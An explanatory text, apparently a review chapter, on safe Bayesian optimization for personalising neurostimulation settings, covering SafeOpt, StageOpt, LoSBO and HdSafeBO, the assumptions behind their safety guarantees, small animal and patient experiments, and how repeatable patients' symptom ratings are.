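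The method of overdose control works well for a single patient too. The algorithm estimates the chance that a setting is too harmful, and does not test the setting if that chance is too high. Results from earlier patients can supply the prior. But the permitted rate has to change, because cancer patients accepted a DLT rate of 20 to 33% when they had few alternatives, whereas someone whose tremor is under control on steady stimulation already has a good one. A DLT also groups very different harms into one yes-or-no category. A patient might reasonably accept frequent brief tingling but almost no risk of a seizure, so a search needs a separate limit for each.

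## Limits learned while the algorithm searches

A search for one patient's best settings needs limits that fit that patient, but those limits are often unknown in advance. Safe Bayesian optimization estimates them during the search. It starts from a setting known to be safe, tests settings near it, and uses the patient's responses to estimate how much further it can safely go.

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt is meant to maximize a single unknown function without ever testing a setting where the function is below a threshold h. The researchers tried it on spinal cord stimulation and on movie recommendations, where an unsafe choice was a film the user would strongly dislike.

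In medicine, benefit and harm are usually different quantities. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) therefore separates them in a successor algorithm called StageOpt. It maximizes an unknown benefit f, such as grip strength, while keeping each of several unknown safety functions g, such as comfort or clarity of speech, above its own threshold h. Each kind of harm can then have its own limit, but only if someone can measure that harm on a scale after every test. Seizures don't fit well, because a patient who comes close to having one may show no sign of it.

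### The rule for admitting a new setting

As in the insulin search, the model's prediction μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) give a pessimistic lower bound on each safety function. SafeOpt and StageOpt also use an upper bound:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).

The multiplier β corresponds to √β in the insulin search. The algorithm admits a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

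ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is the most that the safety function can change per unit of distance. If there are several safety functions, x′ must pass this test for each one.

Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 3. Comfort at 1 mA is at least 6, and the designers assume that it falls by at most 2 points per milliamp. Comfort can then lose 3 points before it reaches the threshold, which takes at least 1.5 mA, so the rule admits every current up to 2.5 mA. Testing the highest admitted current each time might continue like this:

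| Current tested | Comfort is at least | Highest current now admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mA | 6.0 | 2.5 mA |
| 2.5 mA | 5.0 | 3.5 mA |
| 3.5 mA | 4.0 | 4.0 mA |
| 4.0 mA | 3.4 | 4.2 mA |

The steps shrink as comfort approaches the threshold, without anyone having programmed a maximum step.

All of this depends on L. If comfort can actually fall by 4 points per milliamp, it could be 0 at 2.5 mA, and the first step would be unsafe. With the correct L, the rule would have stopped at 1.75 mA.

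### Choosing the next test

The algorithm may test any setting in the safe set, but SafeOpt chooses from two groups. Expanders are settings where a good result would add new settings to the safe set. Before the test at 2.5 mA in the example, comfort there might be anywhere from 3 to 7. A result of 3 would add nothing, but a result of 7 would add currents up to 4.5 mA, so 2.5 mA is an expander. Potential maximizers are settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every other safe setting's lower bound. SafeOpt tests the setting in the two groups with the widest gap between its bounds.

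That choice makes little sense when benefit and safety have different units, because a gap of 2 comfort points can't be compared with a gap of 5 newtons of grip force. StageOpt avoids this problem by working in two stages. It first tests only expanders, until the safe set stops growing or the remaining uncertainty is small. It then searches that set for the greatest benefit, using the κ formula from the tremor example with a plus sign because the aim is now to maximize. The first stage needs only comfort ratings, and the second can use comparisons ("was this better than the last one?") instead of scores.

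In simulations with 625 possible settings and 100 tests, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. The disadvantage for patients is that its first stage deliberately works towards the limit of what they can tolerate before the algorithm tries to improve their treatment.

### The guarantee and its premises

If the premises hold, the probability that every test in the search is safe is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, at most 5 searches in 100 would contain an unsafe test, which is much stricter than allowing a 5% risk at each test. The guarantee applies to the patient's true comfort. Ratings are noisy, so a patient may still rate a safe setting below 3.

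The first premise is that the search starts from a safe setting. For a patient who already has a stimulator, this can be the setting in use. For a new implant, a clinician has to find the first safe setting by the usual trial and error. The starting setting also needs some margin, because if comfort there is only 3.2 and L is 2, the rule allows currents only 0.1 mA higher.

Known smoothness, the L in the rule, is harder to justify. Estimating L from the patient would require tests, which would have to be safe before L is known. There may also be no finite L, because the response can jump when stimulation reaches the motor fibres beside its target or starts a seizure. With several settings, the designers must also decide how to measure the distance between combinations, for instance how many microseconds of pulse width count as much as 1 mA. A poor choice could allow a combination that is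 much riskier than it appears.

Some versions drop L and admit any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold, an option Sui and colleagues describe for cases where L is hard to estimate. These versions still make an assumption about how quickly responses can change between settings, through the model's kernel.

The next premise is an upper limit, B, on the safety function's norm. The norm is a single number that reflects how large the function is and how sharply it varies, and it depends on the kernel. If the kernel has a variance of 1 and gives responses 1 mA apart a correlation of 0.61, as in the tremor example, a function with the value +1 at two currents 1 mA apart has a norm of at least 1.1. If the value is +1 at one current and −1 at the other, the norm is at least 2.3. Measurements can therefore establish a minimum for the norm but not a maximum, because the function may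 dip sharply between the tested currents.

Errors in the ratings must also average zero, and large errors must be about as rare as in a normal distribution with a known spread. A patient who always understates discomfort out of politeness would violate the first condition, with the same effect as a glucose sensor that always reads too high.

Finally, Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a patient's condition and response to stimulation stay the same, even though the treatment is meant to improve both. SafeOpt and StageOpt also rely on this assumption when they update their bounds. After each test, they keep only the overlap between the old and new bounds, so a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it. If a patient's tolerance drops sharply, the old and new bounds may not overlap, and the published algorithms have no step for that case.

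### How wide the bounds have to be

StageOpt's theory sets the multiplier at

β = B + σ√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here σ is the spread of the noise, and γ measures how much the tests so far could have revealed about the function. γ grows with the number of tests, so β does too. With B = 2, σ = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 4.2 and β is about 6.2, but many implementations set β to 2.

The value of β affects which settings a patient can receive. Suppose the model predicts a comfort of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The lower bound is 4.8 with β = 2, so the setting is allowed, but 2.3 with β = 6.2, which is below the threshold of 3, so it is not. Reducing the standard deviation enough to offset the larger β would take roughly ten times as many readings.

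In this formula, safety depends more on B, which the designers have to guess, than on δ, which they can choose freely. Making the guarantee 50 times stricter, with δ = 0.001, raises β only from 6.2 to 7.1, while doubling B to 4 raises it from 6.2 to 8.2.

The original SafeOpt theory was far more cautious. With the same numbers, its formula gives a multiplier of about 470 at the tenth test, which would rule out everything on a ten-point scale. This is probably why people who wanted a working algorithm chose a smaller multiplier.

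StageOpt's upper bound on the length of the search is also very high. For a patient with 20 reachable settings, the values above give a bound of about 47,000 tests to find them all, to within one comfort point. Simulated searches finish much sooner, so the bound is a poor guide to typical performance. But the proof gives no useful assurance that a search of realistic length will find the best setting, whereas its safety guarantee applies from the first test.

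### What happens when the bounds are wrong

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually 2, 3 or 4, and so had lost the guarantee. A rule of thumb can work well if engineers can tune it by trial and error, but these algorithms are meant for situations where even the first violation is unacceptable, so engineers cannot tune them that way.

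They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 tests per run. In the table below, the final result of the search is on a scale from 0% (the safety threshold) to 100% (the best possible value). LoSBO is their own alternative.

| Version | Never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final result |
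|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Computed β, B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Computed β, B correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Computed β, B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs (about 29%) were unsafe with β = 2, while the average across functions was about 4%. The worst case matters in medicine because each patient has one response function, and nobody knows beforehand whether it is a difficult one. When B was set too low, the average violation rate was within the promised 1%, but on one function more than 13% of runs broke the constraint.

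Fiedler and colleagues first corrected the multiplier with Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes it from the data using a newer, tighter formula. The algorithm had no violations when B was correct. But it still needs B, and they argue that nobody can currently derive B from the kind of knowledge engineers have. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work either, because at twice the correct value, about two-thirds of the searches never got started.

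Their second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. It admits x′ after a test at x if

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where y is the measured response and E is the largest possible measurement error. If the patient reports a comfort of 7 at 1 mA and ratings are never off by more than 1 point, true comfort is at least 6. With L = 2, the rule again admits currents up to 2.5 mA. The Gaussian process now only chooses among settings that this rule has admitted, so a poor model can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. The guarantee is also absolute, with no δ.

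This is an improvement, because a clinician can at least discuss how fast comfort might fall, while few people have any intuition about a function's norm. But the perfect safety record in the table was guaranteed, because the experiments gave LoSBO a correct L and a correct error bound. With the wrong L, it would fail in the same way as in the first example.

The error bound is also a demanding assumption for human ratings. LoSBO judges each reading separately and never removes a setting from the safe set, so the most favourable reading counts. Suppose true comfort is 5 and the patient rates the same setting 4.5, 5 and 6.5 on three occasions. With E = 1, the last rating implies that true comfort is at least 5.5, which is wrong. A rating this far above true comfort becomes more likely as the algorithm repeats the test. A designer could choose a larger E, but this shrinks the safe set.

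Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat in a later summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, that the norm can't be reliably bounded at present. They leave practitioners to judge, case by case, whether a bound on slope and noise is justified.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm during the search. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the responses so far, calculates the norm of each, and sets B near the top of the range. As more responses come in, the random functions look more like the real one and the estimate improves. The algorithm needs at least 93 random functions to give 95% confidence that B has a 95% chance of being large enough. If the bounds also hold with 95% probability, the whole search has at least a 0.95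 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of being safe, with the same 95% confidence.

The method worked on simulated robots and a real pendulum, and an estimate based on data is surely better than an arbitrary guess. However, the proof assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The designers choose how the computer generates those functions, including how large their random components may be. A patient with an unusually abrupt response, for whom the limit matters most, could fall outside the range those choices allow.

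### Accepting a stated chance of harm

SafeOpt is designed to avoid every unsafe test. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), Wei, Yi and colleagues give up that aim because it makes searches with many settings too slow or even impossible. SafeOpt has to check every combination on a grid, and just four settings with 20 levels each give 160,000 combinations. In one of their simulated problems, which had 1,000 variables, SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points.

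Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, lets the designer state a probability α, and each test must be safe with at least that probability. With the safety threshold at zero, it admits a setting if

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ 0.

This rule uses the upper bound where SafeOpt uses the lower one. According to the model, the chance that a setting is safe is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rule therefore guarantees a chance of at least 1 − Φ(β), and the designer must choose β so that 1 − Φ(β) is at least α.

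If α is 90%, β must be −1.28 or lower, so the formula subtracts uncertainty and the rule is cautious. The rule is optimistic only when α is below 50%. If α is 30%, for example, β can be as high as 0.52. With β at 0.52, the rule would allow a setting with a predicted value of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, although according to the model that setting is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

Wei and colleagues set β to 2 in all their experiments with HdSafeBO. This setting is extremely permissive, because by their formula it guarantees only a 2.3% chance that each test is safe. In SafeOpt, the same value is moderately cautious.

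The observed results were much better than that. In the 1,000-variable problem, 81% of HdSafeBO's tests were safe, compared with 77 or 78% for the other algorithms. In simulated control of a hand, changing β from 0 to 16 made little difference to safety. So the formal rule probably wasn't what kept most tests safe.

A more likely explanation is that HdSafeBO searches only a small region around the best safe setting found so far. The region shrinks after repeated failures, and any unsafe result counts as a failure. When Wei and colleagues removed this restriction, safety got worse. In their trial with a paralysed patient, clinical knowledge had also already narrowed the choice of settings. They warn that the algorithm may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

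Accepting some violations can be reasonable if each one is brief and minor, such as an unwanted twitch of the leg. But the designer should state an α that the chosen β achieves, and α applies to each test, not to the whole search. HdSafeBO's theory also limits the expected total of shortfalls below the threshold, but the same total could come from many slight violations or one severe one.

### Safe settings that the search cannot reach

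A strictly safe search may never find the best setting, even if that setting is safe. Suppose stimulation is comfortable at 60 Hz and at 130 Hz, but painful around 90 Hz. A search that starts at 60 Hz expands in small steps and stops before the painful range. It cannot learn that 130 Hz is comfortable, because none of the settings it can safely test are close enough to 130 Hz to show this.

Sui and colleagues account for this in SafeOpt's guarantee, which is that the algorithm will get close to the best setting it can reach from its starting point through a chain of safe steps. They argue that no algorithm with the same information could guarantee more.

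The search can also stop where there is no painful gap. If comfort stays at 3.5 across a range of settings and the algorithm can only estimate it to within half a point, the lower bound is 3, exactly at the threshold. The search then can't go any further, even though every setting in the range is safe.

The simplest remedy is to start from several safe settings. A clinician could test 60 Hz and 130 Hz in separate supervised steps, and the algorithm could then search outward from both. This relies on human judgement to get from one frequency to the other, as ordinary programming does.

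HdSafeBO can jump across by itself because a distant, untested setting has a high upper bound, but this takes the risk that SafeOpt avoids. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) develops global safe search for dynamical systems such as robots, where a backup controller can step in if a trial goes wrong. A similar approach might suit a stimulator if discomfort builds up slowly and stops when the current does. It wouldn't work for insulin, which keeps acting after the pump stops, or for a seizure that has already begun.

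### Patients who change

Standard Bayesian optimization gives a response from last month as much weight as one from this morning. Fleming, Pont Sanchis and colleagues (2023) adapt it to patients whose best settings change over time in *From dawn till dusk*. They multiply the usual kernel, which compares settings, by a second kernel that compares when the tests took place.

For gradual drift, such as disease progression, the second kernel is

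(1 − q)^(n/2),

where n is the number of steps between two tests and q is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With q = 0, the algorithm forgets nothing. With q = 0.22, the value that worked best in their simulations of combined drift, a test from ten steps ago keeps only 29% of its original correlation with the present. For daily rhythms, they use a kernel that repeats every 24 hours, so that a response from yesterday morning says more about this morning than one from last night does.

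In tests on a computer model of tremor, the best moment to stimulate within each tremor cycle drifted over 30 days, over each day, or both. The time-varying search followed the drift better than the standard one in all three cases. When the real rhythm was longer or shorter than the assumed one, the periodic kernel alone failed to follow it, as did a fixed daily schedule. Adding forgetting largely corrected this, so combining the two is the sensible choice for patients whose rhythms aren't perfectly regular.

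These simulations had no safety constraint, and adding one would change how the algorithm searches. Suppose the model predicts a comfort of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 before any test, and a noise-free test at the patient's usual setting then measures a comfort of 6. The algorithm uses β = 2 and q = 0.22. The table shows how the lower bound at that setting falls if the algorithm doesn't test it again.

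| Steps since the test | Predicted comfort | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

After three steps, or about 43 minutes of simulated time, even the usual setting no longer meets the threshold of 3. A slower forgetting factor of 0.01 would keep that setting in the safe set for about 60 steps, or 14 hours, but the algorithm would also take longer to detect a real loss of tolerance.

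A safe search that accounts for change over time therefore has to be able to remove settings from the safe set, which SafeOpt's proof does not allow for. It also has to keep asking the patient to reconfirm settings. If the patient is asleep or stops answering, the safe set can become empty, so the device needs a fallback setting that remains approved even when the model's data is out of date.

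## What searches on animals and patients have found

Nobody can fully check whether the assumptions behind safe Bayesian optimization hold in a given patient, so researchers have to test how well it works through experiments. The human experiments are small. Two that tested safe searches on spinal stimulation had one participant each, and two on deep brain stimulation had two and fifteen participants.

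### Searches in rats

Cole, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-OPT*, tested a learned safety limit on rats. Their algorithm was designed for deep brain stimulation and is separate from the similarly named SafeOpt. The rats received stimulation through several electrodes. This stimulation impairs spatial memory at amplitudes that differ from animal to animal, so the algorithm searched for the highest amplitude that did not harm a rat's performance on a memory task.

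This limit matters because similar stimulation may impair memory. The thesis *Characterizing the memory deficits from asynchronous distributed hippocampal stimulation* describes a possible treatment for temporal lobe epilepsy that, in preliminary work, appeared to impair memory in normal rats at 2 and 4 volts.

Cole and colleagues built a simulation with data from one group of rats and used it to configure the algorithm, SAFE-OPT. They then ran SAFE-OPT on new rats and compared it with ordinary Bayesian optimization, which had no safety constraint. SAFE-OPT never selected an amplitude above a rat's own threshold, and it needed about as many tests as the unconstrained method.

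This is encouraging, particularly because the animals were new. But the threshold is an estimate from a noisy memory task, so a test slightly above the true threshold could have been counted as safe. The designers also had a good idea from the first group of how memory responds to amplitude, which they would not have for the first patients to receive a new kind of stimulation.

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes an algorithm that searched for the stimulation current that gave rats the fastest reactions. The rats had to switch between two rules, one that rewarded following a light and one that rewarded choosing a particular side. Each rat completed 155 trials a day for five days. The only protection was a fixed range of 0 to 350 µA, with no learned limit.

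The chosen currents shortened reactions by more than 50 milliseconds compared with no stimulation. The standard current of 300 µA did about as well, but the researchers had needed months of manual testing on many rats to find it, longer than the search took.

On alternate days, the researchers spread the test currents evenly over the range, which led to similar best currents, but more slowly. These tests also revealed a trade-off that a search based on reaction time alone would miss. In most rats, the current that gave the fastest reactions slightly reduced accuracy and made the rats slower to start a trial. For most rats, a current with a slightly smaller effect on reaction time improved all three measures.

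### Spinal stimulation after paralysis

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to look for spinal stimulation that improved grip in a person with tetraplegia, which is paralysis of all four limbs. The algorithm chose which of 32 electrodes to use and in what pattern, and it learned about benefit from comparisons between settings. The researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes exhaustively instead of using the algorithm for them.

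Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm sampled no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. The estimated benefit exceeded that of the physician's best setting after about 400 trials, or seven weeks at the average pace.

The narrow amplitude range probably explains part of the safety record, because raising the current is the most direct way to cause pain and StageOpt did not control it.

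The benefit is also hard to interpret because the comparison uses a fixed grip strength for the physician's best setting, although ten weeks of gripping practice could have strengthened the patient's grip with any reasonable setting. Alternating the physician's setting with the new ones in the final weeks would separate the effect of the settings from the effect of practice.

Wei and colleagues tested HdSafeBO on a person with paraplegia, paralysis of the legs. The algorithm chose the current and the pattern across 16 electrodes, and tried to activate one leg muscle at a time. Electrical recordings from eight muscles gave each setting a selectivity score:

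response of the target muscle / (1 + total response of the other seven).

If the target muscle responds at 0.8 of its maximum and the others add up to 0.6, the score is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5.

The therapists began with 132 trials of settings common in ordinary therapy, which gave the algorithm its first data. Of the 504 trials that followed over a month, the algorithm chose 441 and a therapist chose 63. Three of the algorithm's choices were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury. Selectivity improved for seven of the eight muscles, by between 0.10 and 0.38.

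Each trial delivered only eight pulses, over 0.8 seconds, while the patient sat in a wheelchair. Short trials are a sensible way to explore because a bad setting has little time to do harm. But a setting that is safe for eight pulses may not be safe for an hour, and a sudden leg movement is much more dangerous to someone who is standing.

Some of the improvement may also come from picking the highest of many noisy readings. If every setting were equally selective and the readings had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 441 readings would still be about 0.3 above the average. The bias is smaller if the baseline was also the best of many readings. Measuring the chosen settings again would show how much of the gain is real.

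### Deep brain stimulation for tremor and rigidity

*Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* reports the largest and most automated of these human experiments. Nine people with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor wore a smartwatch that measured their shaking. A Bayesian search used the measurements to choose the next setting, which the system applied to the stimulator automatically.

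The researchers tested the search with a maximum amplitude that a clinician had set beforehand and with one that the algorithm had to learn itself. The search settled after an average of 15.1 settings with the preset limit and 17.7 with the learned one, though the number varied much more with the learned limit (±4.9, compared with ±0.7). The few extra tests are worthwhile if the learned limits are accurate.

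The best automated settings suppressed tremor about as well as the patients' established clinical settings. With only 15 patients, a statistical test could easily miss a modest difference, so this does not prove they are equivalent. As in ADAPT-PD, the result may not apply to people with new implants.

Tremor suits this kind of search because a watch can measure it within seconds, but like beta activity, it does not reveal side effects such as slurred speech.

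In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease* (2021), Louie, Petrucci and colleagues searched for the pulse frequency that best reduced rigidity in two patients. A robotic handle turned each patient's forearm and measured the resistance.

At the first visit, the researchers tested frequencies from 10 to 185 Hz in steps of 5 Hz, in shuffled order. If one caused uncomfortable side effects, they stopped it and tested nothing higher. One patient could tolerate no more than 155 Hz. At a second visit, 4.5 months later for one patient and 9 months later for the other, the search started with four preselected frequencies, then chose eight more within the limits from the first visit. A specialist programmed every frequency and watched for side effects.

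On both visits, each patient's rigidity was lowest at the highest frequency allowed, which was 155 Hz for one patient and 185 Hz for the other. The search needed 12 measurements instead of at least 30. But when Louie and colleagues took evenly spaced frequencies from the first visit's data, they could narrow down the best range about as well as the algorithm had, so the algorithm added little with only one setting to search.

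The safety limit also largely determined the result. The first patient's rigidity fell steadily as the frequency rose above 50 Hz, so with a limit of 140 Hz, the search would presumably have reported 140 Hz as the "optimum".

Neither patient preferred the frequency that the search recommended. After each change, the researchers asked the patient which of the last two settings felt better, considering both symptoms and side effects. Based on a model of their answers, the patients' favourite frequencies were 70 and 89 Hz, which gave around 80% of the greatest reduction in rigidity. The higher frequencies probably had drawbacks that the robot did not measure.

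### Tuning for depression and pain

Psychiatric symptoms respond too slowly for a search like the one for tremor. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) notes that clinicians who program deep brain stimulation for mental disorders wait weeks between changes and rely on noisy reports from patients. The paper proposes measuring whether the stimulation engages the intended brain circuit, which might take only seconds or minutes per setting. A search could then fit into a few sessions in a hospital or clinic.

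The earlier evidence came from simulations in which only the site of stimulation could be adjusted. The rat experiment on cognitive control then worked partly because a rat's reaction time changed within a single trial. According to the rat study, the effect of a setting in comparable human experiments carries over into later trials, so each setting has to be tested over several trials. Faster reactions also don't necessarily mean relief from depression, so doctors would still have to follow the patient's mood for weeks on the chosen setting.

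The rat study cites a 2022 case report in which Bayesian optimization tuned the stimulation of two targets in the cortex of a patient with pain after a stroke. The treatment was successful, but a single case can't show how often the method fails or causes side effects.

### What a record without violations can show

StageOpt had no unsafe trials in 564, but this record doesn't rule out a risk of about 0.5% per trial, or roughly one unsafe trial in 190. That is the usual 95% upper bound, assuming each trial has the same independent chance p of being unsafe. The chance of 564 safe trials in a row is then (1 − p)^564, which falls to 5% when p is 0.53%.

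At that rate, 95% of searches of the same length would include at least one unsafe trial. The record is therefore compatible with a method that runs an unsafe trial in nearly every search, whereas StageOpt's theoretical guarantee is that the whole search will be safe.

The trials were not independent either, because they all involved the same person and the algorithm chose patterns similar to ones already known to be safe. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related trials and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 56 or so trials in each week had a correlation of 0.1, the 564 trials would carry about as much information as 86 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 3.4%.

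Estimates of the risk to other patients depend far more on the number of people tested than on the number of trials. If one person is tested and has no violation, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of people who would have one is 95%. Even if none of the 15 people in the tremor study had a serious side effect, the bound for such effects would be 18%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 people without an event, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

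HdSafeBO made three unsafe choices in 441, a rate of 0.7%, with an upper bound of 1.7% if the trials were independent. This does not show that HdSafeBO is riskier than StageOpt, because the two experiments used different patients, tasks and safety ratings. For example, a large leg movement might not have counted as unsafe in a study mainly concerned with pain.

### How much the algorithms contributed to safety

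Clinicians and researchers helped keep patients safe in all four human experiments. They narrowed the amplitude range for StageOpt and set the initial amplitude limits in the tremor experiment. In the rigidity study, a specialist programmed every frequency. Louie and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was still no automatic way to detect side effects.

Therapists supervised every HdSafeBO trial and, with the patient, supplied the safety scores. The researchers allowed only electrode combinations consistent with clinical experience. In their computer model of the spinal cord, a random choice among 218,000 settings would have been unsafe slightly more than half the time. In the patient, less than 1% of the algorithm's choices were unsafe.

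That difference is not all due to the algorithm. Safety was based on predicted muscle activity in the model, but on ratings by the patient and therapists in the patient search. The patient search also started with 132 trials of ordinary settings. A violation rate for the therapists' own choices would be a more useful comparison.

A better test would keep the range of settings and the supervision the same throughout, but let the algorithm choose the settings in some sessions and use a simple fixed schedule in others. The rat study on cognitive control tested benefit this way. For safety, the closest example is the comparison of SAFE-OPT with an unconstrained search.

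Supervision can also hide violations. If a clinician refuses to program a setting or stops it early, the patient is not harmed, but an unsupervised algorithm would have gone ahead. A trial meant to support home use should therefore report every refusal and early stop, and count them against the algorithm.

### What simulated patients add

As with dose-finding trials, researchers can check a simulated search against known answers, and it can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

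Dastin-van Rijn and Widge used simulations to test a remedy for the excessive testing at the edges of the permitted range. Their simulated searches adjusted amplitude and pulse width over 1,200 tests. When the treatment effect was very small (d = 0.1), the best standard method achieved 22% of the possible benefit. They then changed the model so that it had no uncertainty at the edges or at the safety boundary, which removed the expected gain from testing there and raised the benefit achieved to 70% of the possible total.

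The change should also reduce side effects, because it steers the search away from the settings most likely to cause them. But it only works if the designers know where the safety boundary is. The rat experiment on cognitive control used the same kind of model, adjusted so it could still find the best current if that was at the edge of the range.

Simulations can also show how a treatment that seems robust fails in new patients. In *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation*, Liu (2026) looked for the stimulation with the best worst-case result across five virtual patients. A large language model proposed the brain region and stimulation strength, and a whole-brain simulation scored each proposal by how much the simulated seizure activity varied.

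The search chose weak stimulation of the right hippocampus, which improved the worst patient's score by 1.7%. In a separate group of 20 virtual patients, the same stimulation helped 11 and made 9 worse, with no average benefit (p = 0.90).

The five original patients differed only in how strongly their brain regions were coupled, whereas the 20 differed in the connections between individual regions and in where their seizures began. The worst of five similar patients is a poor guide to the worst patient in a varied population. Even a random sample of five would miss a harmful response that affects one person in five about a third of the time.

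The result also depended heavily on the software version. When Liu retested the original five patients with the current version and its data package, the same stimulation improved the worst score by 10.8% instead of 1.7%. The model leaves out pulse width, frequency and electrode shape, and Liu warns that the range of stimulation strengths searched is not a safety range for a real device. A simulation like this can reveal a weak method before it is used on patients, but a good result is not evidence that a setting is safe.

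### The experiments compared

| Search | Subjects | What the algorithm chose | Safety limits and supervision | Violations | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-OPT | Rats | Amplitude | Learned limit based on memory deficits | None above each rat's threshold | Highest amplitude without a memory deficit |
| Cognitive control | 6 rats | Current | Fixed range of 0–350 µA | No learned limit to violate | Faster reactions, similar to the standard current |
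| StageOpt | 1 person with tetraplegia | Electrode pattern | Learned limit; narrow range of amplitude and frequency | 0 in 564 trials | Better than the physician's best after about 400 trials |
| HdSafeBO | 1 person with paraplegia | Electrode pattern and current | Ratings from patient and therapists; supervision; restricted patterns | 3 in 441 choices | More selective control of 7 of 8 muscles |
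| Tremor | 15 people | DBS settings | Clinician's maximum amplitude or learned limit | Researchers judged the system safe | Similar to clinicians' settings |
| Rigidity | 2 people | Pulse frequency | Limits from an earlier visit; specialist programmed each test | None reported during the search | Same optimum with fewer tests, but patients preferred lower frequencies |

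## Patients' reports as the safety signal

In several of the human searches above, a setting counted as unsafe if it hurt the patient or made them uncomfortable. Clinicians already adjust stimulators mostly based on what patients tell them, so it is natural for an algorithm to learn its limit the same way. This works only if patients' reports are closely linked to the harm the limit should prevent.

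A patient's report of discomfort marks the safety limit directly when the discomfort is itself the harm, as with a muscle cramp. It can also warn of a more serious harm if discomfort begins at a lower setting, but discomfort doesn't always come first. In work on the rat amygdala, researchers linked seizure-like activity to less than half the current at which the animals showed pain. For reports to work as a safety signal, the patient must also feel the effect while the setting is still running, be awake and able to answer, and feel free to complain.

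Nagrale and colleagues describe a simple rule that meets most of these conditions. Before stimulating the brains of six people with epilepsy during a mental task, researchers gave each person one-second bursts at 1, 2 and 4 mA, repeated five times, and asked what the person felt. If someone reported any sensation, the researchers used the next lower current. They also checked brain recordings to confirm that the bursts caused no after-discharges, a type of abnormal brain activity that can develop into a seizure. Because any sensation counts as too much, nobody has to rate it, and the recordings can reveal a harm that the person might not feel. The rule would not suit treatments in which some tingling is normal, such as many forms of spinal stimulation.

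### How repeatable the ratings are

Researchers usually measure repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes in the same person's answers. An ICC of 1 means everyone gave the same score both times, and 0.70 is a common minimum.

Much of the evidence comes from PRO-CTCAE, a US National Cancer Institute questionnaire on which patients report the side effects of cancer treatment. In *Validity and reliability of the simplified Chinese patient-reported outcomes version*, 165 patients answered it twice, one day apart. The median intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures how closely the two sets of answers agree, was 0.85 across the individual questions. *Development and validation of a customised PRO-CTCAE scale for adult-type diffuse gliomas* reports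 that 47 of 53 questions reached an ICC of 0.70 in people with brain tumours, with exceptions including the questions on shortness of breath and flashing lights.

These figures probably overstate how repeatable the ratings are. Patients answer PRO-CTCAE questions about the past seven days, so two answers given a day apart cover six of the same days, and patients may remember what they wrote the day before. Repeatability was lower over longer gaps in *Psychometric Evaluation of the PRO-CTCAE Average Composite Score* (Lee, Dueck and colleagues, 2026), which studied a score that averages several symptoms. The score's ICC was 0.88 to 0.90 after one day, but 0.77 to 0.84 after one to six weeks in patients who said their condition was about the same.

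Scores for some symptoms are much less reliable. *Responsiveness of EORTC QLQ-C30, QLQ-CR38 and FACT-C quality of life questionnaires* followed 34 people on chemotherapy who considered their health stable. The ICC was 0.74 for pain, 0.43 for nausea and vomiting, and 0.33 for diarrhoea. Real fluctuations in the symptoms may explain part of the low reliability.

The noise in one patient's ratings has a standard deviation of S√(1 − ICC), where S is the standard deviation of scores across all patients. If S is 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, the noise is about 1 point when the ICC is 0.85 and about 2 points when it is 0.33. The same noise would produce a lower ICC in a group of more similar patients, so the noise can't be calculated from the ICC alone.

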